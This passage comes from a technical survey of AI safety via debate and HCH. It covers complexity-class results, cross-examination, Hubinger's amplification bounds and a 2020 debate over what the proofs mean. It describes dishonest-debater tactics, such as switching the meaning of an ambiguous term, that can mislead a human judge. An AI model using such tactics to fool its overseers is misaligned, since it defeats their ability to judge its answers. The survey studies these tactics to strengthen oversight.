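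Barnes and colleagues describe these failures without giving error rates, and by late 2019 most of the debates were within the team. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such tactics can defeat capable judges, but they don't show how often this happens.

### How ambiguity protects a false argument

In one debate, about an iceberg with a large air bubble floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower once the air escapes. Its displacement therefore increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean two things here:

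| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |
| The ice that remains | Yes | Not necessarily |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the dishonest debater can switch between them. They can say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, and that it meant the ice and the air when the honest debater denies that the water would spill over. Explaining the switch uses up the honest debater's space and is hard for a judge to follow. In the team's experience, it didn't work reliably. The judge can't simply punish vagueness, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be vague too.

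The same trick works on the prime-counting debate. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says three are "up to 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the three, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the two, she lists 5 and 7. Here Bob could ask in advance whether "between" includes 5, but a debate about harder concepts may not have room to clarify every word.

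Barnes and colleagues relate this to the limit on debate's power. The repeated halving in the PSPACE proof works only if Alice can write down a full snapshot of the algorithm at each midpoint. Suppose an algorithm runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps and uses so much memory that a single snapshot would be longer than the entire debate. Alice makes a false claim about how the run ends. She can describe the midpoint only briefly, so a vast number of snapshots fit her description.

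Bob can handle this while both ends of the disputed run are still precise. Suppose only one midpoint leads to the ending that Alice claims. That midpoint must differ from the true one in at least one bit, so Bob asks Alice for the value of such a bit. If her answer matches the true midpoint, the second half of her claim is false; otherwise, the first half is false.

After another round or two, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all have only vague descriptions. Exponentially many readings of the midpoint may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many others may fit some reading of the end, even if no reading fits both. Bob knows that the claim is false, but he doesn't know which half to dispute, because Alice can still choose a reading that makes whichever half he disputes true. A polynomial number of questions isn't enough to make her settle on one reading.

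### Questioning copies of the opponent

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment just after the opponent made an earlier statement. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit later objections. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. A debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to quote. The judge reads only what a debater quotes, so the questioning itself takes none of the judge's time.

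In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If it does, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If it doesn't, the honest debater attacks the step from that claim to spilled water. A dishonest debater who later changes the meaning contradicts a quotation that the judge can read. The judge is instructed to assume that at least one debater never lies, so clear evidence of a lie decides the debate. If the copy refuses to answer clearly, the honest debater can quote the refusal. The team hoped this would be enough, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rule.

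People can't be copied, so the researchers designed substitutes. In one, players who get an unexpected answer return to the round it concerns, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. This takes good faith, since a losing player could otherwise keep going back. Another version uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer, his partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. Alice's partner then guesses which answer came from Bob's partner, and Alice's team wins outright if the guess is right. The researchers hadn't tested this version. In the online discussion, a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always make the accusation.

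The theoretical case for cross-examination is much stronger than the empirical one. Barnes and colleagues say that it seemed to help in several examples, but they report no accuracy figures for it.

### The proof for NEXP

The proof uses a satisfiability problem with a compressed description. A program of polynomial length takes a number i and returns clause i of a formula that may have 2<sup>n</sup> variables and as many clauses. Each variable is 0 or 1, and each clause is a condition on three variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

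This problem is in NEXP, with the assignment as the solution to check. It is also as hard as any other problem in the class, because every NEXP problem can be translated into it. The translation uses one variable for each bit of the exponentially long solution and one for each bit in a complete record of the algorithm checking it. The clauses require each bit of the record to follow from the few bits it depends on, and require the check to succeed. Conditions that involve more than three variables are split into smaller clauses using extra variables. So a form of debate that solves the compressed satisfiability problem solves everything in NEXP.

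The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists, without writing it down.
2. Bob names a clause.
3. Alice states the values of its three variables.
4. Bob can ask copies of Alice, taken from before he named the clause, for the value of one variable each, and can quote their answers.
5. The judge runs the program to obtain the clause. Alice loses if her three values violate it or if a quoted answer contradicts one of them. Otherwise she wins.

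If a satisfying assignment exists, Alice chooses one before the debate, say the first in numerical order. Her copies follow the same strategy, so they choose the same assignment. Her values satisfy any clause Bob names, and the copies agree with her.

Now suppose that there is no satisfying assignment and that the copies don't answer at random. Let a(v) be the answer a copy gives when Bob asks for variable v. Then a is an assignment, so it violates at least one clause. Bob names such a clause, and Alice loses whichever values she gives for its variables. If she gives the values in a, the judge sees the violation. If she changes any of them to satisfy the clause, Bob asks a copy for a variable she changed and quotes the contradiction.

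Random answers don't save her. Let a(v) be the answer that copies give more often, with ties broken either way, and let Bob choose his clause as before. Alice must again change at least one value, and each new copy then contradicts her with probability at least 1/2. If Bob asks k copies,

$$\Pr[\text{at least one copy contradicts Alice}] \ge 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

With ten copies, this is more than 99.9%.

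A small example has five variables, x<sub>0</sub> to x<sub>4</sub>, arranged in a ring so that x<sub>0</sub> follows x<sub>4</sub>. Clause i requires that exactly one of x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i+1</sub> and x<sub>i+2</sub> is 1. No assignment satisfies all five clauses. If one did, counting the 1s in each clause and adding the counts would give five. But every variable appears in three clauses, so the total must be a multiple of three.

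Alice nevertheless claims that a solution exists. Suppose her copies answer 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 for the five variables:

| Clause | Variables | Copies' answers | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1 | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> | 0, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 2 | x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 3 | x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>, x<sub>0</sub> | 1, 0, 1 | No |
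| 4 | x<sub>4</sub>, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |

Bob names clause 3. If Alice gives the values 1, 0, 1, she loses at once. If she says that x<sub>3</sub> is 0, the clause appears satisfied, but Bob asks a copy for x<sub>3</sub> and gets 1. Without the copies, she could answer 1, 0, 0 whichever clause he named and win every time.

With only five variables, Bob could also have asked for all of them in the open. That is impossible with 2<sup>100</sup>. (A ring is so regular that ordinary debate could settle a huge one by repeated halving, but nobody knows a similar shortcut for compressed formulas in general.)

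### What the proof assumes about the debaters

Bob has to know what Alice's copies would say to find the clause that their answers violate. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because both debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that a copy might work only on its own side of the argument and miss what its opponent had worked out. The reply was that the two debaters could share their internal computation as well as their trained parameters, roughly as if one model were answering twice.

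The assumption matters a lot. In the ring of five, Alice could rotate the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 by a random number of places, and each rotation violates a different clause. If all her copies knew the rotation and Bob didn't, he would name the violated clause only one time in five. With 2<sup>100</sup> clauses and assignments that violate just one, Bob would almost never guess which one.

Barnes and colleagues think that ruling out such secrets leaves the game with no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side wants to change, and they worry that training could be unstable. When Alice's claim is false, Bob names the clause that her assignment violates. Against that choice, she would do better with an assignment that violates a different clause, and then Bob would want to change too. Randomizing doesn't help her, because without a shared secret her copies would contradict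 each other. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it.

This affects the definition of debate's verdict, which refers to optimal play by both sides. The proof avoids the difficulty by letting Bob respond to Alice's whole strategy, including everything her copies would say. That defines a verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that two models training against each other will converge to it.

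An older theorem reaches NEXP without giving anyone this knowledge. It uses two cooperating provers who can't communicate with each other and who encode the solution in a special way. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras make the provers compete because the main theorems about cooperating provers fail when the verifier relies on a black box such as human judgment. They also replace the assumption of unlimited computing power with protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies one such model.

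*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) also uses the word "cross-examination", but for the last stage of its protocol. Nobody questions copies of the debaters in that stage, and it doesn't take debate beyond PSPACE/poly.

### Whether NEXP is also an upper limit

NEXP is also an upper bound if only Bob can cross-examine and Alice's strategy is deterministic. Her strategy is a table of what she or a copy would say in every possible situation. Debates have polynomial length, so the table has exponentially many entries. An algorithm can check in exponential time a proposed table against every way Bob could play, which puts the problem in NEXP.

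Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, had found the same connection 25 years before. They studied games between two players with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time referee, and varied what the players could see and remember. A player with "imperfect recall" may have to act without knowing what happened earlier. Cross-examination puts a debater in much the same position, because the copies answer without knowing what the main debater has said since. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the main results:

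| What the players see and remember | Problems the game can solve |
|---|---|
| Both see every message | PSPACE |
| Messages are private, both players remember their own, and there is one round | PSPACE |
| The same, with polynomially many rounds | EXP |
| Only the player who argues for "yes" forgets | NEXP |
| Only the player who argues for "no" forgets | coNEXP |

The class coNEXP consists of the problems in NEXP with their "yes" and "no" answers exchanged. One example is deciding whether a compressed formula has no satisfying assignment.

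Gutoski and Watrous (2004) explain in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that the EXP result combines two proofs. Feige and Kilian showed that games with private messages and many rounds can solve every problem in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo showed that these games can solve no problems outside EXP. So privacy alone can raise a game's power from PSPACE to EXP, and a player who forgets can raise it to NEXP.

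The rules of Barnes and colleagues let either debater cross-examine the other. Such a debate covers both NEXP and coNEXP, because whichever debater claims that a satisfying assignment exists can be made to commit to it. NEXP can therefore be the exact limit of two-sided cross-examination only if NEXP equals coNEXP, which few theorists expect.

For games in which both sides forget, Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, reports lower and upper bounds that don't quite match. These games can solve every problem that an exponential-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for NP, a black box that answers NP questions, here exponentially long ones. They can solve no problems outside the second level of the exponential hierarchy. A typical question at that level is whether Alice has an exponentially large table that beats every exponentially large table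 Bob might have. Players in these games can keep their random choices secret, so the bounds are only a rough guide to cross-examination between debaters who know each other's strategies. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* lists debate with cross-examination at NEXP but says that all its results are only lower bounds.

### What this adds to the comparison with HCH

HCH of polynomial depth with ordinary text messages can solve only problems in PSPACE. If PSPACE and NEXP differ, debate with cross-examination can therefore solve problems that no such HCH tree can, whatever instructions the people in the tree follow.

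The earlier method for computing a debate's value inside HCH fails here because it evaluates each unfinished debate separately. In the ring of five, Alice has a winning reply to each clause considered alone, so a tree using this method would return a win for her. Cross-examination also requires her replies to be consistent across different possible debates, and a person looking at one position can't check that.

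HCH has something like Alice's copies, since it consists of people who answer separate questions without seeing the rest of the tree. If a million of them are asked for the values of a million variables, none can adapt an answer to suit the others. But they have no satisfying assignment to consult. Each person has only polynomial time to look for one, and no message is long enough to contain it. In debate, Alice finds the assignment, and the judge benefits from her search without seeing most of it.

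Suppose a debater claims that a conflict-free timetable exists for a rail network so large that nobody could read all of it. The opponent picks a junction, the judge looks at three entries, and the copies show whether those entries were already part of the plan. If there is such a timetable, this process can establish that it exists even though no person has written it down, either on one page or in pieces across an HCH tree. A tree that couldn't construct the timetable might have to answer that it didn't know.

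Cross-examination lets debate solve problems beyond the reach of ordinary HCH, but it may also bring the two answers closer together on questions that both schemes can handle. Debate gives the same answer as a fixed HCH tree only if the judge understands each question as the people in the tree do. Alice breaks that condition if she changes the meaning of "the iceberg" depending on which branch Bob chooses. This kind of ambiguity led the team to cross-examination, which can restore the condition by letting Bob quote her earlier definition.

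## July 2020: HCH without a depth limit reaches EXP, and with pointers every decidable problem

The comparisons with debate so far have limited HCH to polynomial depth, which keeps it within PSPACE. The original definition has no such limit. In July 2020, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that, without a depth limit, weak HCH reaches at least PSPACE and strong HCH reaches every problem an algorithm can solve. A follow-up on July 22 raised the result for weak HCH to EXP. Weak HCH's apparent advantage over debate comes from the different depths that the two results assume, and it disappears when both schemes have the same depth.

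### What "accessing" a class means

Like Irving and colleagues, Hubinger modeled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the model, M, unlimited computing power. H can ask M questions during training. A scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every yes-or-no problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every optimally trained M answer every instance correctly.

Under this definition, the human only has to know that M is optimal, even if she can't check its answers, because her strategy ensures that no optimal M answers wrongly. She may use a different strategy for each problem, so the definition measures the range of problems a scheme can solve.

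For amplification, training has reached its optimum when

$$M(q) = H(q, M)\quad\text{for every question } q.$$

M gives the answer that the human would give with M's help. If every chain of her subquestions ends in a question that she answers alone, M's answers are uniquely determined and match HCH's. Hubinger's strategies meet this condition, though the original definition of HCH also allows endless chains.

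### From whole tapes to single cells

To show that HCH reaches a complexity class, Hubinger had the people in the tree imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. In each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol there, moves the head by at most one cell and may change its state.

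In the PSPACE proof, each copy of the human carries out one step of the machine. Her question contains a full snapshot of the machine: its state, the symbol under the head and everything on the tape to the left and right. She works out the next snapshot, sends it to another copy and passes back that copy's reply. The copy who sees the machine stop reports whether it accepted. If the machine uses polynomial memory, each snapshot fits in a message, but the machine may run for exponentially many steps, so the chain may contain exponentially many copies.

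The snapshots limit this proof to PSPACE, however long the chain is. A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill exponentially many tape cells, and no message in weak HCH can hold a tape that long.

The EXP proof avoids this by never sending the tape. A copy is asked only what cell j contains after step i and whether the head is there. If the machine runs for 2<sup>100</sup> steps, i and j have at most 31 decimal digits each. In general, a number up to 2<sup>m</sup> takes about m binary digits, so a question of polynomial length can refer to any cell at any step of an exponentially long run.

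The machine's head moves at most one cell per step, so the content of cell j after step i follows from the contents of cells j−1, j and j+1 after step i−1. The person asks three copies about those cells and applies the machine's rule to their replies. A person asked about step 0 reads the answer off the original input. We can assume that the machine always returns to cell 0 before stopping and stays unchanged afterward, so the person at the top calculates a number of steps by which it must have finished and asks about cell 0 after that many steps.

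For example, a small machine with two states, "carry" and "done", can add 1 to a binary number written with the lowest digit first. In the carry state, if it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves right. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and enters the done state. To keep the example short, it stops wherever it finishes. Starting from 1, 1, 0 (the number 3), it runs as follows, where a state next to a symbol marks the head's position.

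| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, carry | 1 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1, carry | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0, carry |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1, done |

The result, 0, 0, 1, is the number 4. Suppose the person at the top wants to know what cell 2 contains after step 3:

1. She asks about cells 1, 2 and 3 after step 2. The replies are "0", "0, carry" and "blank". A machine that reads a 0 in the carry state writes 1 and finishes, so she answers "1, done".
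2. The copy who answered for cell 2 had asked about cells 1, 2 and 3 after step 1. She heard "1, carry", "0" and "blank", and concluded that the head had just moved in from the left, onto an unchanged 0.
3. The copy who answered "1, carry" had asked about cells 0, 1 and 2 at the start. The copies below her read "1, carry", "1" and "0" off the input, so she knew that the head had moved from cell 0 to cell 1.

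Nobody sees more than three cells at once, and the same rule works however long the tape is.

Hubinger's own version counts cells from the head and has separate questions for the machine's state and for the rest of the tape. One of its rules mistakenly returns a symbol that the machine has just overwritten, but this is easy to fix. These questions first appeared in Hubinger's proof for another scheme, market making. A reader then sketched a similar argument for amplification, and Hubinger, who already had a draft, published the correction.

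### Why ordinary text stops at EXP

For a machine that runs for 2<sup>100</sup> steps, this tree has 2<sup>100</sup> levels and 3 to the power 2<sup>100</sup> people at the bottom. Almost all of them repeat one another's work, because there are only about 2<sup>200</sup> different pairs of a step and a cell to ask about. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organization that studied how to split up hard questions, suggests saving every answer and looking it up when the same question comes back. Applying this to the whole tree shows that weak HCH can't go beyond EXP.

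Suppose that for an original question of length n, no message in the tree is longer than p(n) bits, where p is a polynomial. Then there are fewer than 2<sup>p(n)+1</sup> possible questions. An ordinary program can make a table with one row for each and fill it in:

1. Go through the empty rows, working out what the human would do with each question.
2. When she asks a subquestion, look up the answer in the table. If that row is still empty, leave the current row for later.
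3. If she reaches an answer, write it in her row.
4. After the last row, start again from the top, until the row for the original question is full.

If the recursion always ends, every pass fills at least one new row. Otherwise, each unanswered question would be waiting for another unanswered question, and we could follow the chain of waiting questions forever. The program therefore needs no more passes than there are rows. If the human takes at most t(n) steps per question, and a lookup takes no longer than that, the running time is roughly

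$$2^{p(n)+1} \times 2^{p(n)+1} \times t(n)^2,$$

which is exponential in a polynomial of n. Weak HCH therefore solves only problems in EXP. Since Hubinger showed that it can solve all of them, its reach without a depth limit is exactly EXP.

The argument works only if the human is deterministic, answering the same question the same way each time, because the table has only one row for each question. It also requires a limit on message length that depends on the original question. If each copy could send a message slightly longer than the one she received, messages could grow without limit as they passed from copy to copy. The chain from the PSPACE proof could then carry a tape of any length, and HCH would no longer be limited to EXP.

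### Pointers and the corrected list

Strong HCH removes the limit on memory. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could read in the 15 minutes each worker has. With a pointer to the list, a worker opens only the parts she needs.

Hubinger used pointers to improve the chain in which each copy carries out one step of a machine. The tape becomes a linked list, in which each piece of text holds one symbol and pointers to its neighbors. A copy receives the machine's state and pointers to the tape around the head. She reads one symbol, applies the rule, stores the change and sends the new pointers to the next copy. The amount of work she does doesn't depend on the length of the tape.

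Strong HCH can therefore run any machine that eventually stops. This lets it solve every decidable problem, meaning one that some algorithm always answers correctly, however long it takes. Ought also notes that recursion with pointers can imitate any Turing machine. If every person is an algorithm and the recursion always ends, strong HCH can solve only decidable problems, because a program could carry out the whole recursion.

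Hubinger classified several other schemes in the same way. The correction changed three entries in the list:

| Scheme | How it works | Original entry | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies an unaided human | P | P |
| Debate | Two models argue and the human picks a winner | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification with weak HCH | The model copies a human who has its help | PSPACE | EXP |
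| Approval-based amplification | A human with the model's help grades its answers | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modeling | A reward model learns an assisted human's evaluations, and an agent learns to score well on them | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what the human will conclude, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question copies of each other | NEXP | NEXP |
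| Amplification with strong HCH | Messages may contain pointers | All decidable problems | All decidable problems |
| Market making with pointers | Arguments and predictions may contain pointers | All decidable problems | All decidable problems |

Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling reach the same complexity class as weak HCH because the human can grade an answer by how close it is to the one she would have given with help. The model then does best by giving that answer. Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier proved only that recursive reward modeling reaches NP.

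Every entry is a lower bound, so a scheme may be stronger than its entry. Weak HCH's entry rose from PSPACE to EXP because Hubinger found better instructions for the human, while the scheme stayed the same. Somebody might also find better instructions for a debate judge, so we can't conclude from the list alone that weak HCH is stronger than debate. That conclusion would require an upper bound on debate, and the known one, PSPACE, applies only when debates have polynomial length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this condition when they equate "efficient debate" with PSPACE.

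### Long games are as powerful as deep trees

A 1981 theorem describes how a game's power changes as the game gets longer. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied Turing machines that can split into several branches at each step. At some steps the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all branches do.

These machines are games in another form. As Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, explains, we can let one player choose the branch at the "at least one" steps and an opponent choose it at the "all" steps. The machine accepts exactly when the first player can force a win. Its running time is the length of the game, and its memory is the size of a position. Chandra and colleagues proved that

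$$\begin{aligned}\text{alternating polynomial time} &= \mathrm{PSPACE},\\ \text{alternating polynomial space} &= \mathrm{EXP}.\end{aligned}$$

A game with polynomially many moves therefore gives PSPACE. If only the size of the positions is polynomial, the game can last much longer and gives EXP. Exponentially many moves are enough because there are only exponentially many positions. Chandra and colleagues show that the machine can count its steps and reject after that many without changing which inputs it accepts.

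Fortnow notes that deciding who wins at checkers on an N-by-N board, for example, would be among the hardest problems in PSPACE if the rules limited the number of turns to a polynomial in the size of the board. The actual rules have no such limit, and J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that under them the problem is among the hardest in EXP. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes the same pattern in many other two-player games.

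The proof of the EXP theorem contains both arguments about weak HCH. Chandra and colleagues show that long games can solve every problem in EXP through questions about one cell of a machine's tape at a time, as Hubinger did 39 years later. They prove the upper bound by making repeated passes over a table of all positions to label them. Minea's *Lecture 35* (2019) gives short versions of both proofs.

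The argument about cells turns directly into a debate. Alice claims that a cell has certain contents after step i. She states the contents of the three cells it depends on, and the judge checks that they imply her claim. Bob picks one of the three for Alice to defend in the same way, and they continue until they reach the start of the run.

In the small machine above, cell 2 really contains "1, done" after step 3. Suppose Alice claims that it contains a plain 0, with no head there:

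| Alice's claim | Her support | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|
| After step 3, cell 2 is a plain 0 | After step 2, cells 1 to 3 were a plain 0, a plain 0 and blank | Cell 2 |
| After step 2, cell 2 was a plain 0 | After step 1, cells 1 to 3 were a plain 1, a plain 0 and blank | Cell 1 |
| After step 1, cell 1 was a plain 1 | At the start, cells 0 to 2 were a plain 1, a plain 1 and a plain 0 | Cell 0 |

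Alice's support always leads to her claim, so each round passes the judge's check. But the judge can see from the input that the head starts on cell 0, so Alice loses. Alice could have defended a true claim, as in the prime-counting debate.

The judge needs to remember only the current claim. Irving and colleagues considered a similar judge, who can follow only a few statements at a time in a 100-statement debate. They noted that such a judge is still strong enough for PSPACE if each statement has polynomial length. Such a judge is strong enough for EXP if the debate can last exponentially long.

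The debate about cells takes one round for each step of the machine, so a run of 2<sup>100</sup> steps needs 2<sup>100</sup> rounds. The midpoint snapshots that shorten the PSPACE debate would be too long for a debater to state. Asking only for the relevant part of a snapshot doesn't help either, since one cell at the end can depend on about 2<sup>100</sup> cells halfway through. If debates of polynomial length could solve every problem in EXP, PSPACE would equal EXP.

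Chandra and colleagues also describe their machine without any players. Each process starts several offspring, waits for their reports, combines them with AND or OR, and reports the result to its parent. This is an HCH tree in which each person has a very simple job, so one machine can represent both debate and HCH. Both reach PSPACE at polynomial depth and, with short messages, EXP at exponential depth.

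Market making also suggests that competition isn't what limits debate. It relies on an adversary, yet Hubinger placed it at EXP while amplification was still at PSPACE. In the EXP proof, the adversary can support an argument by citing the other model's predictions on further questions. Those predictions can rest on still others, so the recursion has no depth limit.

The usual definitions give the two schemes different depths partly because of how they train. A debate has to finish before the judge can name a winner, so a debate of 2<sup>100</sup> rounds would never produce feedback. Amplification gets feedback on one level at a time, and a perfect M would be right at every level, however deep the tree. But if each round of training adds one level, a tree 2<sup>100</sup> levels deep takes 2<sup>100</sup> rounds to build, so this procedure couldn't reach the optimum described by the EXP result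 in practice.

Depth doesn't explain why cross-examination reaches NEXP. Weak HCH stays within EXP at any depth, so if EXP and NEXP differ, debate with cross-examination can solve problems that weak HCH can't.

### Pointers in debate

Cross-examination can hold Alice to an exponentially large object because Bob can ask a copy of her about any part of it. The object can't be much larger than that, because Bob has to identify the part in a question of polynomial length. Pointers remove this limit too. In a version of debate based on an idea of Christiano's, Alice commits to a table of any size. The debaters can give the judge a pointer to one of its entries, and the judge can move the pointer to a neighboring row or column.

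Alice can use such a table to record a machine's entire run, with one row for each step and one column for each cell. If she is wrong about how the run ends, either her first row doesn't match the input or some later entry doesn't follow from the three above it. Bob points to the mistake, and the judge checks it by looking at a few entries. In the small machine's table, if Alice changes the last entry from "1, done" to a plain 0, Bob points to it. The judge moves the pointer up one row, finds "0, carry" there, and knows that the machine should have written a 1.

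The judge does the same small amount of work however long the run is, so debate with pointers can solve every decidable problem, as strong HCH can. For a large enough table, a pointer's full address would be too long to read, so the judge must be able to follow and move the pointer without seeing that address, just as people in strong HCH pass on references they haven't opened.

Debate with pointers also gives correct verdicts on some problems that aren't decidable. If the question is whether a program ever stops, Alice can commit to the finished run if there is one, and Bob can expose any fake run. But no algorithm could play Alice's side perfectly, because it could be used to decide which programs stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

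The two schemes need very different depths to solve the same decidable problem. In Hubinger's construction for strong HCH, the chain of copies is as long as the machine's run. In the debate, Alice commits to the run and Bob points to one mistake, so two moves are enough.

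## 2020 to 2026: what equal complexity classes prove about equal answers

At equal depth, debate and HCH reach the same complexity classes: PSPACE at polynomial depth and, with short messages, EXP at exponential depth. This doesn't show that they give the same answers, because the theorems let a theorist choose the person after seeing the problem.

### The order of the quantifiers

Irving and colleagues state their theorem in this order: for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a judge for whom optimal debate solves it. The definition in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* has the same order, with a strategy for the human in place of the judge. Write L(q) for the correct answer to question q of problem L, V<sub>H</sub>(q) for debate's verdict when person H judges, and A<sub>H</sub>(q) for HCH's answer when H sits at every node. The class results then have the form

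$$\forall L\ \exists H\ \forall q:\ V_H(q) = L(q), \qquad \forall L\ \exists H'\ \forall q:\ A_{H'}(q) = L(q).$$

"Same answers" is a different statement:

$$\forall H\ \forall q:\ V_H(q) = A_H(q).$$

Under the class results, H and H′ can be different people with nothing in common, but in the last formula the same person fills both roles.

A small example shows how far apart the jobs can be. Suppose a woman follows two rules about prime numbers:

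- As a node in HCH, she asks three copies of herself whether 2, 3 and 5 divide the number. The copies do the division correctly. If none of the three divides it, she answers "prime".
- As a judge, she hears Alice claim that the number is prime and lets Bob reply with two smaller factors. She is short of time, so she only checks that the last digit of their product is right. If it is, Bob wins.

| Question | HCH's answer | Bob's reply | Debate's verdict | Truth |
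|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | Yes | 7 × 13 | No | No |
| Is 97 prime? | Yes | 3 × 29 | No | Yes |

HCH gets 91 wrong because nobody in the tree tries 7, while Bob has a reason to try it in debate. Debate gets 97 wrong because 3 × 29 is 87, which ends in the same digit as 97. The same person gives different answers in the two schemes, and neither scheme is always better. Testing for primes is in P, so the class results guarantee only that a better-instructed person would get both numbers right under either scheme.

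HCH and debate can give opposite answers to every question even though both schemes reach PSPACE. An algorithm standing in for the person can tell from the form of its input whether it is answering a question or judging a debate, so it can combine two unrelated procedures. For any PSPACE problem, one procedure can solve it through HCH while the other judges debates about the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped. Both procedures exist because PSPACE contains the complement of every problem in it.

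To get the same answers, we need an assumption that connects how the human judges to how she answers. In the debate over a fixed HCH tree, the assumption was that the judge accepts Alice's claim exactly when she would have given that answer herself after hearing the same subanswers. The woman in the example doesn't judge this way. If she did, Alice could defend "prime" for 91 by pointing out that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, and debate would give the same wrong answer as HCH instead of the correct one.

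Unequal complexity classes prove more than equal ones. Suppose debate with cross-examination solves some problem that no HCH tree of polynomial depth can solve, as it does if PSPACE and NEXP differ. If the judge who makes debate work then serves as the HCH node, HCH must answer infinitely many of the problem's questions incorrectly. If there were only finitely many errors, she could memorize the correct answers and HCH would solve the problem. But the questions HCH gets wrong might all be longer than any that people would ask. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of the question, and any finite list of questions is in P because an algorithm can store the answers. So neither equal nor unequal classes determine whether debate and HCH agree on the questions people will actually ask.

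### The 2020 dispute over what the classes mean

The results also assume optimal play and a human who makes no errors. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader argued that the first assumption undermines the case for all of these schemes:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At their training optimum, debate, HCH and the related schemes solve problems outside P.
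3. So nobody can build a machine that behaves as the optimum requires.
4. The existing arguments for the schemes' safety are about behavior at the optimum.
5. So those arguments don't show that any machine we could build would be safe.

The second step assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE, which the reader acknowledged.

A second commenter replied that P is only a stand-in for what the human can do. On that reading, the first step becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans can't, which is much less plausible. The first commenter had read P literally, because the proofs have the human carry out polynomial-time tasks that look nothing like ordinary human work. The first commenter also found it plausible that AI gives at most a polynomial speedup over people.

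The second commenter answered that the literal reading leads to a false conclusion. If humans can solve everything in P, and machines can solve nothing outside it, then machines can't solve anything that humans can't. The commenter thought the premise about humans was the false one. A person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P, but can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability in general is among the hardest problems in NP. This is because a complexity class only limits how the work grows with the size of the problem, and whether a person can solve a particular problem depends on whether they have enough time and patience to do the work.

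I read neither side as fully answering the other.

The second commenter is right that the complexity classes describe people badly, but the pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on taking them literally. In the debate over an algorithm that runs for 2<sup>100</sup> steps, an honest Alice has to know what the algorithm's memory contains after 2<sup>99</sup> steps. No machine will find this out by running the algorithm, and if neither debater knows it, the theorem doesn't determine who wins.

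Hubinger had assumed what the proofs needed, and he thought it reasonable to treat the results as something like analogies that indicate each scheme's theoretical power. He agreed that arguments about the optimum don't automatically carry over to real models. He didn't see this as necessarily bad news, since it meant that researchers need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. The second commenter compared the proofs to those in reinforcement learning, where nobody expects to meet the conditions exactly but an algorithm with a convergence proof deserves more trust.

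That commenter also thought some of the proofs were better analogies than others. In debate's PSPACE proof, the debaters narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also the reason to expect honesty from real debates. In the HCH proofs, people imitate a Turing machine step by step, which nobody expects a real amplification system to do. Two schemes can therefore be listed under the same complexity class when only one of the proofs reflects how its scheme would actually work.

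### Why a black-box judge needs two debaters

In an interactive proof, a single powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who can ask random questions. The well-known theorem IP = PSPACE, from around 1990, states that such proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, as debate can. If one untrusted model is enough, it isn't obvious why anyone would train two models to argue.

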